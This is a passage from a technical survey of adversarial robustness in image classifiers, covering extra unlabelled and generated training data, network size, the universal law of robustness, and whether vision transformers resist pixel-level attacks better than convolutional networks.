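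Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, turned this into a procedure called robust self-training. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and used it to predict labels for 500,000 more. They then trained a new network on both sets with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that penalises any change in the network's predictions when a picture is altered within the budget.

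The extra images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the web collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn. Most images in that collection don't belong to any CIFAR-10 class, so Carmon and colleagues selected images with a classifier trained on the ten classes plus an eleventh for "none of these". They took the 50,000 best matches per class and removed any that were close to a test image. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, with robust accuracy measured under their strongest attack at a perturbation size of 8/255.

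| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, 50,000 labelled pictures | 84.9% | 55.4% |
| Robust self-training, 500,000 more pictures | 89.7% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary self-training, the same 500,000 more | 96.4% | 0% |

The last row is the most informative result in this literature on whether more data alone would remove adversarial vulnerability. The network was trained on the same elevenfold training set, with the same guessed labels, but without attacks during training. Its clean accuracy was 0.4 points higher than the labelling classifier's, but it had no robustness. The general-failure view predicts this result when the number of images grows and the training objective stays the same.

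Zhai and colleagues tested whether unlabelled pictures could replace labelled ones. They kept the labels of 5,000 or 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and hid the rest, so the experiment added no new pictures. With seven-step PGD in training, the unlabelled pictures raised robust accuracy from 30.5% to 33.5% with 5,000 labels and from 37.5% to 42.5% with 10,000. Labels for all 50,000 gave 50.0%. When the training attack took only one step, robust accuracy was 0.1% and 2.3%, although clean accuracy was higher than with the seven-step attack. Training on attacked pictures gives almost no robustness if the attack is too weak, as Mądry and colleagues had found for FGSM.

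Labels for the extra training images added little robustness on SVHN, which has 73,000 core training images and 531,000 easier extra ones. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, Carmon and colleagues measured 75.3% robust accuracy with the core set alone, 86.0% when they added the extra images without labels, and 86.4% when they added the labels too.

Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, found much the same on CIFAR-10 with a nearly identical method. With only 4,000 labels, robust accuracy was 32.5%. Adding 32,000 unlabelled pictures raised it to 54.1%, compared with 55.5% when those pictures had their true labels. In another test, the unlabelled data improved robust accuracy by 6.3 points even though the classifier that guessed the labels was wrong on 48% of pictures. Uesato and colleagues reasoned that the network mainly learns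 stability from the extra pictures, which it can do even when their labels are wrong.

Their results with new pictures were weaker than Carmon and colleagues'. They too drew on 80 Million Tiny Images, but evaluated their networks with MultiTargeted, an attack they had found considerably stronger than PGD with random restarts. On a network of the same size, TRADES without extra data had 52.58% robust accuracy. Adding 100,000 pictures gave 52.64%, 200,000 gave 53.35%, and 500,000 gave only 48.99%. The paper's headline figure, 56.30%, combines 200,000 extra pictures with a network about three times as deep. The pictures alone account for 0.8 of the 3.7 points gained over TRADES, though the larger network might not have helped without them.

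Uesato and colleagues blamed the drop at 500,000 on pictures that didn't belong to any CIFAR-10 class. They had kept pictures whose search words matched a class and ranked them by the confidence of an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, which had no "none of these" option. This is plausible, since the 500,000 pictures that Carmon and colleagues added helped a great deal. But Carmon and colleagues still saw a noticeable gain when only half of their added pictures were relevant, so irrelevant pictures may not fully explain the drop. They also found diminishing returns, with 100,000 pictures giving about half the benefit of 500,000, but cautioned that tuning difficulties made the trend hard to judge.

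The choice of attack explains part of the disagreement between the two papers. TRADES kept 55.4% accuracy under Carmon and colleagues' strongest attack, about three points more than under MultiTargeted, so their seven-point gain might also shrink under a better attack. Another of their gains, however, was measured without an attack, so a stronger one can't reduce it. They trained a network to give stable answers under heavy random noise and then classified each picture by a vote over many noisy copies. For such a classifier, one can prove that no change below a certain size alters the answer. The unlabelled pictures raised the provable accuracy at 2/255 from 58.6% to 63.8%, though this budget is only a quarter of the usual one and the network again had to be trained explicitly for stability.

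### When more data widens the gap

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered data somewhat. In *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020), Chen, Min and colleagues proved that more training data does not always fix this, although it was natural to hope it would. They compared the losses of an adversarially trained classifier and an ordinary one on unaltered test data and called the difference the cross generalization gap.

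Their main setting again has two Gaussian clouds, with a mean of μ and noise of σ in each coordinate. The classifier is linear with a fixed cap on each weight, and its loss, −y(w·x), keeps falling as correct answers become more confident. If the budget ε is larger than μ, the gap grows with every added example and approaches a positive limit. If ε is smaller than μ, the gap first grows and then shrinks to zero.

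An attacker can cancel any feature whose average is smaller than ε, so robust training gives such a feature no weight, even if it is informative on unaltered data. With few examples, however, the measured average is noisy and often exceeds ε by chance, so the robust classifier uses the feature. With many examples, the measured average approaches its true value below ε, and the robust classifier stops using the feature. An ordinary classifier keeps the feature and gets better at using it with more data.

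Even when ε is smaller than μ, the growing phase can be long. The gap is certain to widen as long as n is below

2 · log( 1 / (1 − ε/μ) ) · (σ/μ)²,

when ε is close to μ. For ε = 0.9μ and noise twice as large as the signal, that is only 18 examples. For a feature whose noise is a hundred times its signal, it is about 46,000, nearly the size of CIFAR-10's training set.

In *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) went further and showed that more data can make the robust classifier worse in absolute terms on unaltered data. In the same Gaussian setting, its test loss falls steadily as data is added if the attacker is weak. If ε is only slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and then falls again. If ε is at least as large as μ, the loss eventually rises with every added example. They proved a similar result for ordinary classification errors in a two-dimensional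 problem with points on either side of a line, where more data always makes the classifier worse if the attacker's budget is large enough. They call this problem highly simplified and unlikely to suit real data, but they also saw the effect in experiments with support vector machines and linear regression.

These theorems are consistent with the experiments on unlabelled images because they concern performance on unaltered data, so robust accuracy could still rise while the gap widens. The harm also requires a perturbation budget that is large compared with the signal in individual features. Neither paper tests deep networks on photographs.

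The prediction can be checked on CIFAR-10, where the gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers shrank with more data but did not close. With 50,000 pictures, the ordinary classifier in Carmon and colleagues' experiment had a clean accuracy of about 96.0% and TRADES had 84.9%, a difference of 11 points. With 500,000 more pictures, the figures were 96.4% and 89.7%, a difference of less than 7 points. The comparison is approximate because the two robust networks had slightly different architectures. At 8/255 on this dataset, then, more data seems to help the clean accuracy of adversarially trained classifiers as well as their robustness, provided the pictures are relevant.

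### Generated images

The owners of 80 Million Tiny Images withdrew the collection because it contained offensive images, and many fields have no similar source of extra data. By 2020, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.87% with extra images and 57.14% without. In *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*, Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) tried to close this gap with images from generative models, networks that learn to produce new images resembling their training set. They used only generative models trained on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 images.

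Rebuffi and colleagues were mainly trying to prevent robust overfitting. In ordinary training, test accuracy rarely falls, even when training runs too long. In adversarial training, robust accuracy on test pictures typically begins to fall about two-thirds of the way through, while robust accuracy on the training pictures keeps rising. They showed that adding 500,000 real pictures removes this decline completely.

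Enlarging a dataset with altered copies of its pictures is less effective, because a cropped or partly covered picture stays close to the original. A useful extra picture should be about as close to the unseen test pictures as to the training pictures. Unlike the altered copies, the real pictures from the web collection came close to this ideal. One standard alteration, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one picture into another, did help when the team also averaged the network's weights over the course of training, bringing robust accuracy to 60.07%.

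The team compared pictures from three generators trained on the same 50,000 pictures: a diffusion model, which makes a picture by removing noise step by step; BigGAN, which is trained to make pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones; and VDVAE, which learns to compress and rebuild pictures. The diffusion model's pictures helped most, raising robust accuracy to 63.58%, 6.44 points above the previous best without outside pictures. Combining generated pictures with altered copies of real ones gave 64.20%.

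Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues extended their work in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), which reached 66.10% on CIFAR-10, nearly nine points above the previous best without outside pictures and slightly above the best with them. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the result rose 3.29 points to 33.49%. The method resembles robust self-training. An ordinary classifier labels the generated pictures, and the final network trains on real and generated pictures together. The training objective includes a worst-case attack on every picture, real or generated.

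They also tried a deliberately crude generator. For each class, they fitted a single Gaussian to the training pictures and drew 100,000 samples from it. The samples look like very blurry patches of colour. Robust accuracy still rose by 0.93 points when these samples made up a fifth of each training batch, but it fell when the samples made up more than half.

Gowal and colleagues explained this with idealised conditions. The classifier that labels the generated pictures must be accurate on realistic ones. If the final network has limited capacity, the generated pictures should also follow the same distribution as real ones, because otherwise the network uses capacity to be stable around pictures it will never be given. If the network had unlimited capacity, the generator would only need to produce every realistic picture occasionally and never produce one that is adversarial for the labelling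 classifier. Blurry samples can therefore help a little. But real networks have limited capacity, so better pictures help more, and of the four serious generators they compared, the diffusion model produced pictures that covered the real distribution most closely.

*Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) studied the same idea, which it called proxy distributions, using generated images in place of real ones. Its robustly trained networks are available through RobustBench, so others can attack them.

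Higher-quality generated pictures reduced the number needed. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) kept adversarial training but replaced the earlier diffusion model, DDPM, with a newer one, EDM. With one million EDM pictures, a network reached about the same robust accuracy at 8/255 as Gowal and colleagues had reached with 100 million DDPM pictures, and its clean accuracy was 3.62 points higher. Against attacks limited by overall (ℓ2) size, at a budget of 128/255, the largest network had 84.86% robust accuracy, 4.44 points above the previous best, and 95.54% clean accuracy.

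The success of generated pictures also weakens the idea that CIFAR-10 was too small. The lower bound by Schmidt and colleagues covers every learning algorithm, including one that first trains a generator on the available examples and then learns from its output. Gowal and colleagues gained nearly nine points this way without new photographs, so the earlier figure of 57% cannot have been the limit for 50,000 pictures. However, a diffusion model brings its own assumptions about what pictures look like, which is one of the ways around the bound that Schmidt and colleagues had left open.

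## Larger networks

Researchers who collect more training pictures usually enlarge the network as well, and Mądry and colleagues had expected larger adversarially trained networks to be more robust. If size also helped networks trained on unaltered pictures, developers would gain robustness without extra work, because they were building larger networks anyway.

### Ordinary training

Su, Zhang and colleagues compared 18 published ImageNet networks from seven design families in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018). The smallest, a MobileNet meant for phones, had 0.5 million weights and an accuracy of 41.5% on unaltered pictures. The largest had 144 million weights, and the most accurate, NASNet, reached 82.7%. For each network, the team took 1,000 pictures, dropped those the network already got wrong, and searched for the smallest change to each remaining picture that would produce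 a randomly chosen wrong label. The attacks succeeded almost every time on every network, so the team measured robustness by the size of the change.

More accurate networks tended to be easier to fool. Su and colleagues fitted a line to the six networks with the best combinations of accuracy and robustness. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, the smallest successful ℓ∞ change was about

0.062 + 0.029 · ln(error rate).

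Halving the error rate therefore lowers the required change by 0.02, or about five steps on the 0-to-255 scale. The formula gives 0.038 for AlexNet, a 2012 network with an error rate of 43.1%, and 0.011 for NASNet, which has an error rate of 17.3%.

More accurate networks classify more of the hard pictures correctly, so excluding each network's mistakes gives them a harder test. Su and colleagues checked for this by repeating the attacks on the 327 pictures that all 18 networks classified correctly, and found the same trend. But six hand-picked networks are weak evidence for a law, and they differ in many ways besides accuracy.

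A network's design mattered more than its size. AlexNet and ResNet-152 both have about 60 million weights, but according to the fitted line, fooling AlexNet requires twice as large a change to the image as fooling ResNet-152. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, deeper versions were slightly harder to fool under the ℓ∞ measure.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had isolated the effect of size better. They multiplied the number of filters in every layer of one ImageNet network, Inception v3, by a factor between 0.5 and 2. They measured robustness as accuracy on attacked images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Under ordinary training, this ratio was highest at an intermediate width, and they suspected that the widest networks overfitted in some way.

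Mądry and colleagues reported that "capacity alone helps" against one-step attacks. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) disputed even this, finding that widening a small network brought no real robustness once the tests included the Carlini-Wagner attack. Carmon and colleagues' ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network was large by the standards of 2019, yet had no robust accuracy at 8/255.

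### Adversarial training

Under adversarial training, size has its clearest effect on very small networks. Mądry and colleagues started with an MNIST network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, then repeatedly doubled its size. The smallest networks gave every digit the same label when trained against PGD, although they learned to classify digits under ordinary training. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked digits fell. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 weights, and reached about 95% at 3 million.

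On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues trained on batches in which half the pictures carried a one-step attack. They aimed the attack at the class the network considered least likely, because with plain FGSM, which uses the true label, the trained network learned to recognise the attack's traces and scored higher on attacked pictures than on unaltered ones. With this training, the accuracy ratio kept rising with width and approached 1 at twice the normal width. Adding two blocks of layers raised accuracy under the one-step attack at 4/255 from 74.0% to 75.7%.

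However, this robustness hardly extended to stronger attacks. Under an iterative attack with the same budget, the normal-sized adversarially trained network had 7.5% accuracy, compared with 5.5% for an ordinary one. Wider networks usually did better against iterative attacks too, but none came near a ratio of 1. Training on iterative attacks did not help, and Kurakin and colleagues guessed that "much larger models" might be necessary.

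Batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values by the average and spread of the current batch, may have been a bigger obstacle than network size. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) trained ResNet-152 on ImageNet against 30 steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 16/255, four times the usual one. Robust accuracy was 20.9% when they mixed attacked and unaltered pictures in equal numbers, as Kurakin and colleagues had, and 39.2% when they used only attacked pictures. They traced the difference to batch normalisation, because attacked and unaltered pictures have different averages and a mixed batch combines them. When they replaced it with a step that rescales each picture separately, mixed batches gave 39.0%.

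Xie and Yuille then added layers. The table gives accuracy against 2,000 steps of PGD, again at 16/255. The attacker had to make the network output a randomly chosen wrong label, so these figures are not comparable with results for untargeted attacks.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 62.1% | 42.2% |
| ResNet-200 | 63.5% | 43.8% |
| ResNet-338 | 65.4% | 44.6% |
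| ResNet-518 | 66.7% | 46.2% |
| ResNet-638 | 67.2% | 46.7% |

Robust accuracy was still rising at 638 layers. Going from 152 to 338 layers added 2.4 points of robust accuracy, while the same step under ordinary training added only 0.5 points of clean accuracy. Xie and Yuille concluded that networks considered deep for ordinary classification are still shallow for adversarial training. But quadrupling the depth added only 4.5 points, a quarter of the gain from removing unaltered pictures from the training batches. These gains barely show under a weaker attack of ten PGD steps, where the ResNet-152 trained on mixed batches scored 56.2% and ResNet-638 scored 57.2%.

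*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) varied the width and depth of WideResNets separately on CIFAR-10. A WideResNet's name gives its number of layers and then its width multiplier. Without extra training images, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 50.80% for WideResNet-28-10 to 53.24% for WideResNet-46-20. With 500,000 extra images, it rose from 58.41% to 61.14%.

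Depth seemed slightly more useful than width. WideResNet-46-15 and WideResNet-28-20 take about the same time to train, and the deeper one was ahead by 0.96 points without extra images and 0.66 points with them. These margins are small, though. Ten runs of the smallest network varied by about 0.23 points, and a few of the larger networks did worse than smaller ones.

Gowal and colleagues then combined larger networks with better training: the TRADES objective, a smoother activation function, and averaging the weights over the course of training. Their WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million weights, had 65.88% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with extra pictures and 57.20% without. The previous record with extra pictures was 59.53%, set by a WideResNet-28-10 with 36 million weights. The new training methods raised a network of that size to 62.80%, and the larger network added another 3.08 points.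 Size thus accounted for about half the improvement, roughly one point for each doubling in the number of weights.

Making a network larger also does not prevent gradient masking. Another WideResNet-70-16, trained with the MART method, scored 71.08% against twenty steps of PGD but 60.63% against stronger attacks.

### The universal law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) gave a mathematical reason why robust networks might have to be large. A classical rule of thumb is that fitting n data points takes about n adjustable weights. Bubeck and Sellke proved that fitting them smoothly takes on the order of n·d weights, where d is the number of values in each input.

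They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest possible ratio between a change in a function's output and the Euclidean change in the input that caused it. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with the boundary at 0. To get a picture of a cat classified as a dog, an attacker must move the output by at least 1, which requires changing the picture by at least 1/L, a minimum that grows as L shrinks.

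The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, so that even the best possible rule has an average squared error of σ². If a function with p weights fits the training data with an error clearly below σ², then, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

L ≥ C · √(nd/p),

where C depends on the noise and on how far below it the error lies. With only n weights, L is at least of the order of √d. With nd weights, the bound falls to a constant.

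The proof starts with a single function and random labels of +1 and −1. In many high-dimensional distributions, including Gaussian clouds and spheres, a smooth function has nearly the same value almost everywhere, which is a form of isoperimetry. For at least one of the two labels, the probability that the function outputs it on a random input is therefore below about exp(−d/L²). Both labels occur many times among the n points, so the chance that this function fits all the points is at most about exp(−nd/L²).

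A network with p weights can represent infinitely many functions, but only about exp(p) of them differ noticeably, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of these fits the data is therefore at most about

exp(p − nd/L²).

This is tiny unless p is at least nd/L², and rearranging that condition gives the law. The law also applies to a small network made by compressing a large trained one, because the argument depends on how many functions the small network can represent, however it was trained.

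For a network with D layers, the basic version of the bound has D·p in place of p. This version favours depth over width, as did Gowal and colleagues' comparison. The match may be a coincidence, because Bubeck and Sellke also showed that depth's advantage nearly disappears if the layers' combined amplification stays within reasonable limits.

The noise assumption matters because, without noise, a small and smooth function might fit the data perfectly. It also helps answer an older objection. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* had argued that robustness doesn't require high capacity, pointing to the nearest-centroid classifier, which stores one average picture per class and resists attack when properly regularised. That classifier is too simple to memorise noisy labels, so the law, which concerns the size needed to memorise them smoothly, doesn't apply to it.

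Later work has extended the result. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) dropped the requirement that the data satisfy isoperimetry.

### Counting weights for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures with 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. WideResNet-70-16 has well over that many weights, 267 million. Yet when trained without extra pictures, it classified 85.29% of unaltered test pictures correctly and only 57.20% of attacked ones, so for about 28 in every 100 test pictures, an attacker could still change a correct answer to a wrong one.

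This doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows that a network needs enough weights to fit the data smoothly. Training may not find a smooth fit even when the network has enough weights. An ordinarily trained network with 267 million weights meets the theorem's requirement just as well as an adversarially trained one.

A smooth fit to the training pictures also doesn't guarantee robust accuracy on new ones. To show that about nd weights can suffice for a smooth fit, Bubeck and Sellke built a function with n(d + 1) weights by adding up bumps, one centred on each training point and as high as that point's label. In their idealised setting, the points lie so far apart that the bumps don't overlap. The function fits every training point and is smooth everywhere. But a new point would almost always fall outside every bump, where the function outputs zero and so gives no useful label. The law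 relates training error to L, while robust accuracy is measured on unseen pictures, and they call the connection between the two an open problem.

Adding data raises the number of weights the law requires, because the network has more points to fit. With 500,000 extra pictures, nd is about 1.7 billion, six times the number of weights in WideResNet-70-16. With the 100 million generated pictures used in later work, it would be about 307 billion. The extra pictures nevertheless made Gowal and colleagues' network more robust. They helped it generalise to new pictures, which the law doesn't cover, and a network can learn from them without memorising their noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training once the error reaches the noise level could avoid the law's requirement. Gowal and colleagues did stop early, but their criterion was robust accuracy on held-out pictures.

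The figure of 154 million is only a rough guide. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) states the law with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512 in the bound on L. With that factor, and the other constants set to 1, the bound for CIFAR-10 exceeds 1 only for functions with fewer than about 600 weights. As with the theorem by Schmidt and colleagues, only the growth rate could apply to photographs.

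The number of pixel values probably overstates d as well, because photographs make up only a small part of all possible pictures. For MNIST, using the raw count of 784 gives 47 million weights, but Mądry and colleagues' networks became robust with between 200,000 and 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke therefore used an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150, which lowers the prediction to between 1 and 10 million. If the effective dimension of CIFAR-10 is below about 700, the 36 million weights of WideResNet-28-10 are enough, and a shortage of weights can't explain why that network fails.

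Bubeck and Sellke also applied the law to ImageNet, in a passage they called highly speculative. Using 14 million pictures and an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 values in each picture, they estimated that a robust network would need 10 to 100 billion weights. The robustly trained ImageNet networks of the time had between 100 million and 1 billion. They wrote that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet "simply because we are a couple orders of magnitude off" in scale.

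This estimate depends heavily on its inputs. It assumes training on all 14 million pictures in ImageNet, but researchers usually train robust classifiers on a subset of about 1.3 million, which would require about a tenth as many weights. Bubeck and Sellke also cite a published estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, though they doubt that it suits their setting. With that value, even the full collection would require only 560 million weights, a size that robustly trained networks had already reached.

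## Vision transformers

The classifiers with more training data or more parameters still used convolution. In 2020, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google introduced the vision transformer (ViT), which uses almost none, so it is a more direct test than capsule networks of whether convolution causes adversarial vulnerability.

In a convolutional network, each unit in the early layers depends on only a few neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches, typically 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a vector. In each layer, patch i then receives a weighted average over all the patches,

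zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ,

where vⱼ is a vector computed from patch j. The weights aᵢⱼ, known as attention, add up to 1, and the network computes them anew for every picture from how well patches i and j match. An extra vector, the class token, gathers information from the patches and determines the label.

There were two reasons to think vision transformers might resist attacks better. Every patch can draw on the whole image from the first layer, so a local disturbance might matter less. Transformers also seem to rely less on high-frequency detail, meaning edges and textures that change within a few pixels, and the perturbations PGD finds mostly look like fine static. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2021) also cited earlier work in which attention-based language models resisted small changes better than older designs.

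### Favourable results in 2021

In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Shao, Shi and colleagues (2021) ran AutoAttack on published networks trained without adversarial examples, using 1,000 ImageNet images. At a perturbation budget of 0.001, a small transformer, ViT-S/16, kept 48.1% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for VGG16, the best of the plain convolutional networks. A transformer trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights are perturbed, kept 59.8%.

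Others found the same ordering. In *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* (2021), Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges also used 1,000 ImageNet pictures and concluded that both plain transformers and hybrids with convolutional parts were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021), Benz, Ham and colleagues reported that 20 steps of PGD at 0.3/255 made the transformer ViT-B/16 misclassify 63.6% of pictures, compared with 86.3% for ResNet-50.

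Shao and colleagues also obtained provable guarantees, which no stronger attack can overturn. They put a denoising network in front of each classifier and, like Carmon and colleagues, took a vote over noisy copies of each picture. This guaranteed that ViT-S/16 would classify 39.7% of pictures correctly under any change with a Euclidean size of up to 0.5, compared with 26.8% for ResNet-50. But the denoiser worked better with the transformer. Under random noise alone, the combined system classified 64.8% of pictures correctly with ViT-S/16 and 47.8% with ResNet-50, a difference large enough to account for the gap in the guarantees.

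A test of the fine-detail explanation split an ordinary PGD perturbation into high and low frequencies and added only one part back to the image. At a budget of 0.01, the high frequencies alone reduced ResNet-50 to 3.3% accuracy but ViT-B/16 only to 33.4%. The low frequencies alone left ResNet-50 at 59.0% and ViT-B/16 at 55.8%, but they might do more damage in an attack restricted to coarse patterns from the start, since PGD had optimized each perturbation over all frequencies at once. Adding convolutional layers at the front of a transformer removed part of its advantage. Under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.001, ViT-B/16 kept 39.8% accuracy, while a version that received its input from a ResNet kept 27.7%, despite having higher clean accuracy (84.0% against 75.7%).

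Benz and colleagues suggested another cause. A convolutional network responds to a feature wherever it appears, so an attacker can repeat a harmful pattern all over the picture. They trained a small convolutional network, a small transformer and a small fully connected network, which has neither convolution nor attention, to tell a single picture of a vertical stripe from one of a horizontal stripe. Fooling the convolutional network took a change of Euclidean size 12.55, compared with 27.82 for the transformer and 25.06 for the fully connected network. The attack on the convolutional network covered the picture with stripes. If this toy result carries over to photographs, lacking convolution helps more than having attention, but Benz and colleagues called the link vague.

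### The advantage shrinks as the budget grows

A budget of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. Saving the attacked picture as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase such a change. The usual ImageNet budget, 4/255, is almost sixteen times as large. The table gives Shao and colleagues' own results for accuracy under AutoAttack at budgets in between.

| Budget | In brightness steps | ViT-B/16 with SAM | ViT-S/16 | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
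|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 59.8% | 48.1% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 26.0% | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| 0.005 | 1.28 | 8.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

ViT-S/16's lead over VGG16 falls from 31 points to less than 6 before the attacker's budget reaches 1/255, one full step in pixel value, and disappears well before the standard budget. Benz and colleagues' figures show the same pattern. At 1/255, PGD fooled ViT-B/16 on 97.5% of images and ResNet-50 on 99.5%. At 3/255, the rates were 99.9% and 100%.

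In *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk (2021) reached the opposite conclusion from Shao and colleagues, using perturbation budgets of the usual size or larger (0.031 for CIFAR-10 and 0.062 for ImageNet). They tested transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer models, which are ResNets pretrained on a much larger image dataset. Every network, including a transformer with 99.1% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, had 0% accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack and under the step-adjusting version of PGD that AutoAttack uses.

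Bhojanapalli and colleagues let attacks change each pixel by at most one brightness step, a limit at which the transformers' advantage is already small. They concluded that transformers and ResNets are equally vulnerable to PGD, but among networks trained only on ImageNet's standard 1.3 million pictures, the transformers seemed more robust than ResNets of the same size.

The ranking depends on the strength of the attack as well as the budget. Under one-step FGSM, the most robust network in Mahmood and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test was a Big Transfer model, with 85.2% accuracy, compared with 56.3% for the best transformer. In Shao and colleagues' tests at a budget of 0.001, a Swin transformer, which limits attention to small windows, kept 40.0% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD, more than any of the older convolutional networks. Under AutoAttack it kept 7.9%, less than ResNet-18's 14.3%. A weak attack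 can therefore reverse the ranking in either direction, and not every transformer is ahead even at the smallest budget.

Vision transformers and convolutional networks differ in which adversarial images fool them. Mahmood and colleagues computed attacks on a Big Transfer model, which is convolutional, and found that only 5.7% of them fooled a large transformer on CIFAR-10, and 11.8% on ImageNet. When they computed the attacks on the transformer instead, 42.5% and 34.3% fooled the Big Transfer model. These results limit the early finding that adversarial examples carry over between networks trained for the same task. Combining the two kinds of network could help against an attacker who doesn't have the weights, since few changes fool both. But Mahmood and colleagues defeated the pair with a white-box attack that blends the gradients of both networks.

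### Differences in training

Most of these comparisons used networks that different teams had trained in different ways. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that researchers had compared a ResNet-50 with 25 million weights to a transformer with 86 million, and had trained them with different data, durations and image augmentations. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million weights designed for training on ImageNet alone. After 100 passes through the data, clean accuracy was 76.9% for the ResNet and 76.8% for the transformer. Under AutoAttack with a perturbation size of 0.001, accuracy was 17.8% for the ResNet and 22.1% for the transformer. At 4/255, both had 0% accuracy.

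The gap of 4.3 points is much smaller than Shao and colleagues had measured. Their DeiT-S, which its designers had trained with a second network as teacher, kept 43.1% under the same attack at the same budget. Nearly the same architecture therefore gave results 21 points apart. The test images also differed, but the training recipe seems to matter more at this budget than the choice between convolution and attention.

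However, Shao and colleagues used published networks because they argued that a common training recipe could favour some architectures. In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) trained 49 architectures with the same number of passes through the training data, the same learning-rate schedule and the same simple image alterations. Only the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, differed. Convolutional networks used SGD and transformers used AdamW, because transformers fail to train with SGD. ViT-B/16 had a clean accuracy of 66.7% under this common recipe, compared with 75.1% under a recipe designed for transformers.

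Tang and colleagues still found transformers more robust to attack than convolutional networks of similar size, but less robust to natural noise. The different optimisers probably don't explain the transformers' advantage under attack, since AdamW mostly made large convolutional networks less robust.

This conflicts with Bai and colleagues less than it appears to, because their claim of equality rests mainly on networks trained against attacks. The main comparison of architectures in *Robust ART* used networks trained without attacks and a budget of 0.5/255. In that kind of setting, Bai and colleagues' transformer was slightly ahead too. Tang and colleagues' ranking changed with larger budgets. Under PGD, DeiT beat the convolutional ResNeXt at 0.5/255 but lost to it at 2/255. Tang and colleagues also gave each network a worst-case score, roughly the share of pictures on which every attack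 in a set failed. For ViT-B/16 this was 22.3% at their smallest budgets, 0.06% at the middle ones (2/255 under the ℓ∞ measure) and zero at the largest.

The networks also differed in the size of their pretraining sets. Shao and colleagues found that pretraining on more pictures did not improve robustness unless the training included attacks. Two convolutional networks pretrained on 100 million and 940 million pictures kept 6.5% and 8.1% accuracy under attacks with a budget of 0.001, less than the 13.2% of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet alone. Tang and colleagues also found that pretraining on the full ImageNet lowered the worst-case scores of both families. But Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that robustness rose with the size of the pretraining set.

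Benz and colleagues' figures suggest how such a rise can happen. At 0.3/255, a pretrained ViT-B/16 misclassified 63.6% of images under PGD, compared with 68.3% for one trained on the standard ImageNet set. But the pretrained network's error rate was already about five points lower before any attack, which accounts for its whole lead. At 1/255, it did slightly worse than the other network. None of these studies found that pretraining without attacks gave useful robustness at 4/255. This fits Carmon and colleagues' finding that extra images gave an ordinarily trained network no such robustness.

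### Attacks on coarse patterns

Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that the usual attacks were biased against convolutional networks, because they mostly add fine detail. The Fourier transform represents a picture as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (how strong it is) and a phase (where its peaks lie). Kim and colleagues attacked the pixel values, the magnitudes or the phases, each time minimising

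λ · (size of the change) − (classification loss).

They varied λ to produce attacks of many strengths, and measured strength by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher for smaller distortions. If every pixel value changes by ε, the PSNR is −20 · log₁₀ ε decibels, which is 60 for ε = 0.001, 48 for ε = 1/255 and 36 for ε = 4/255.

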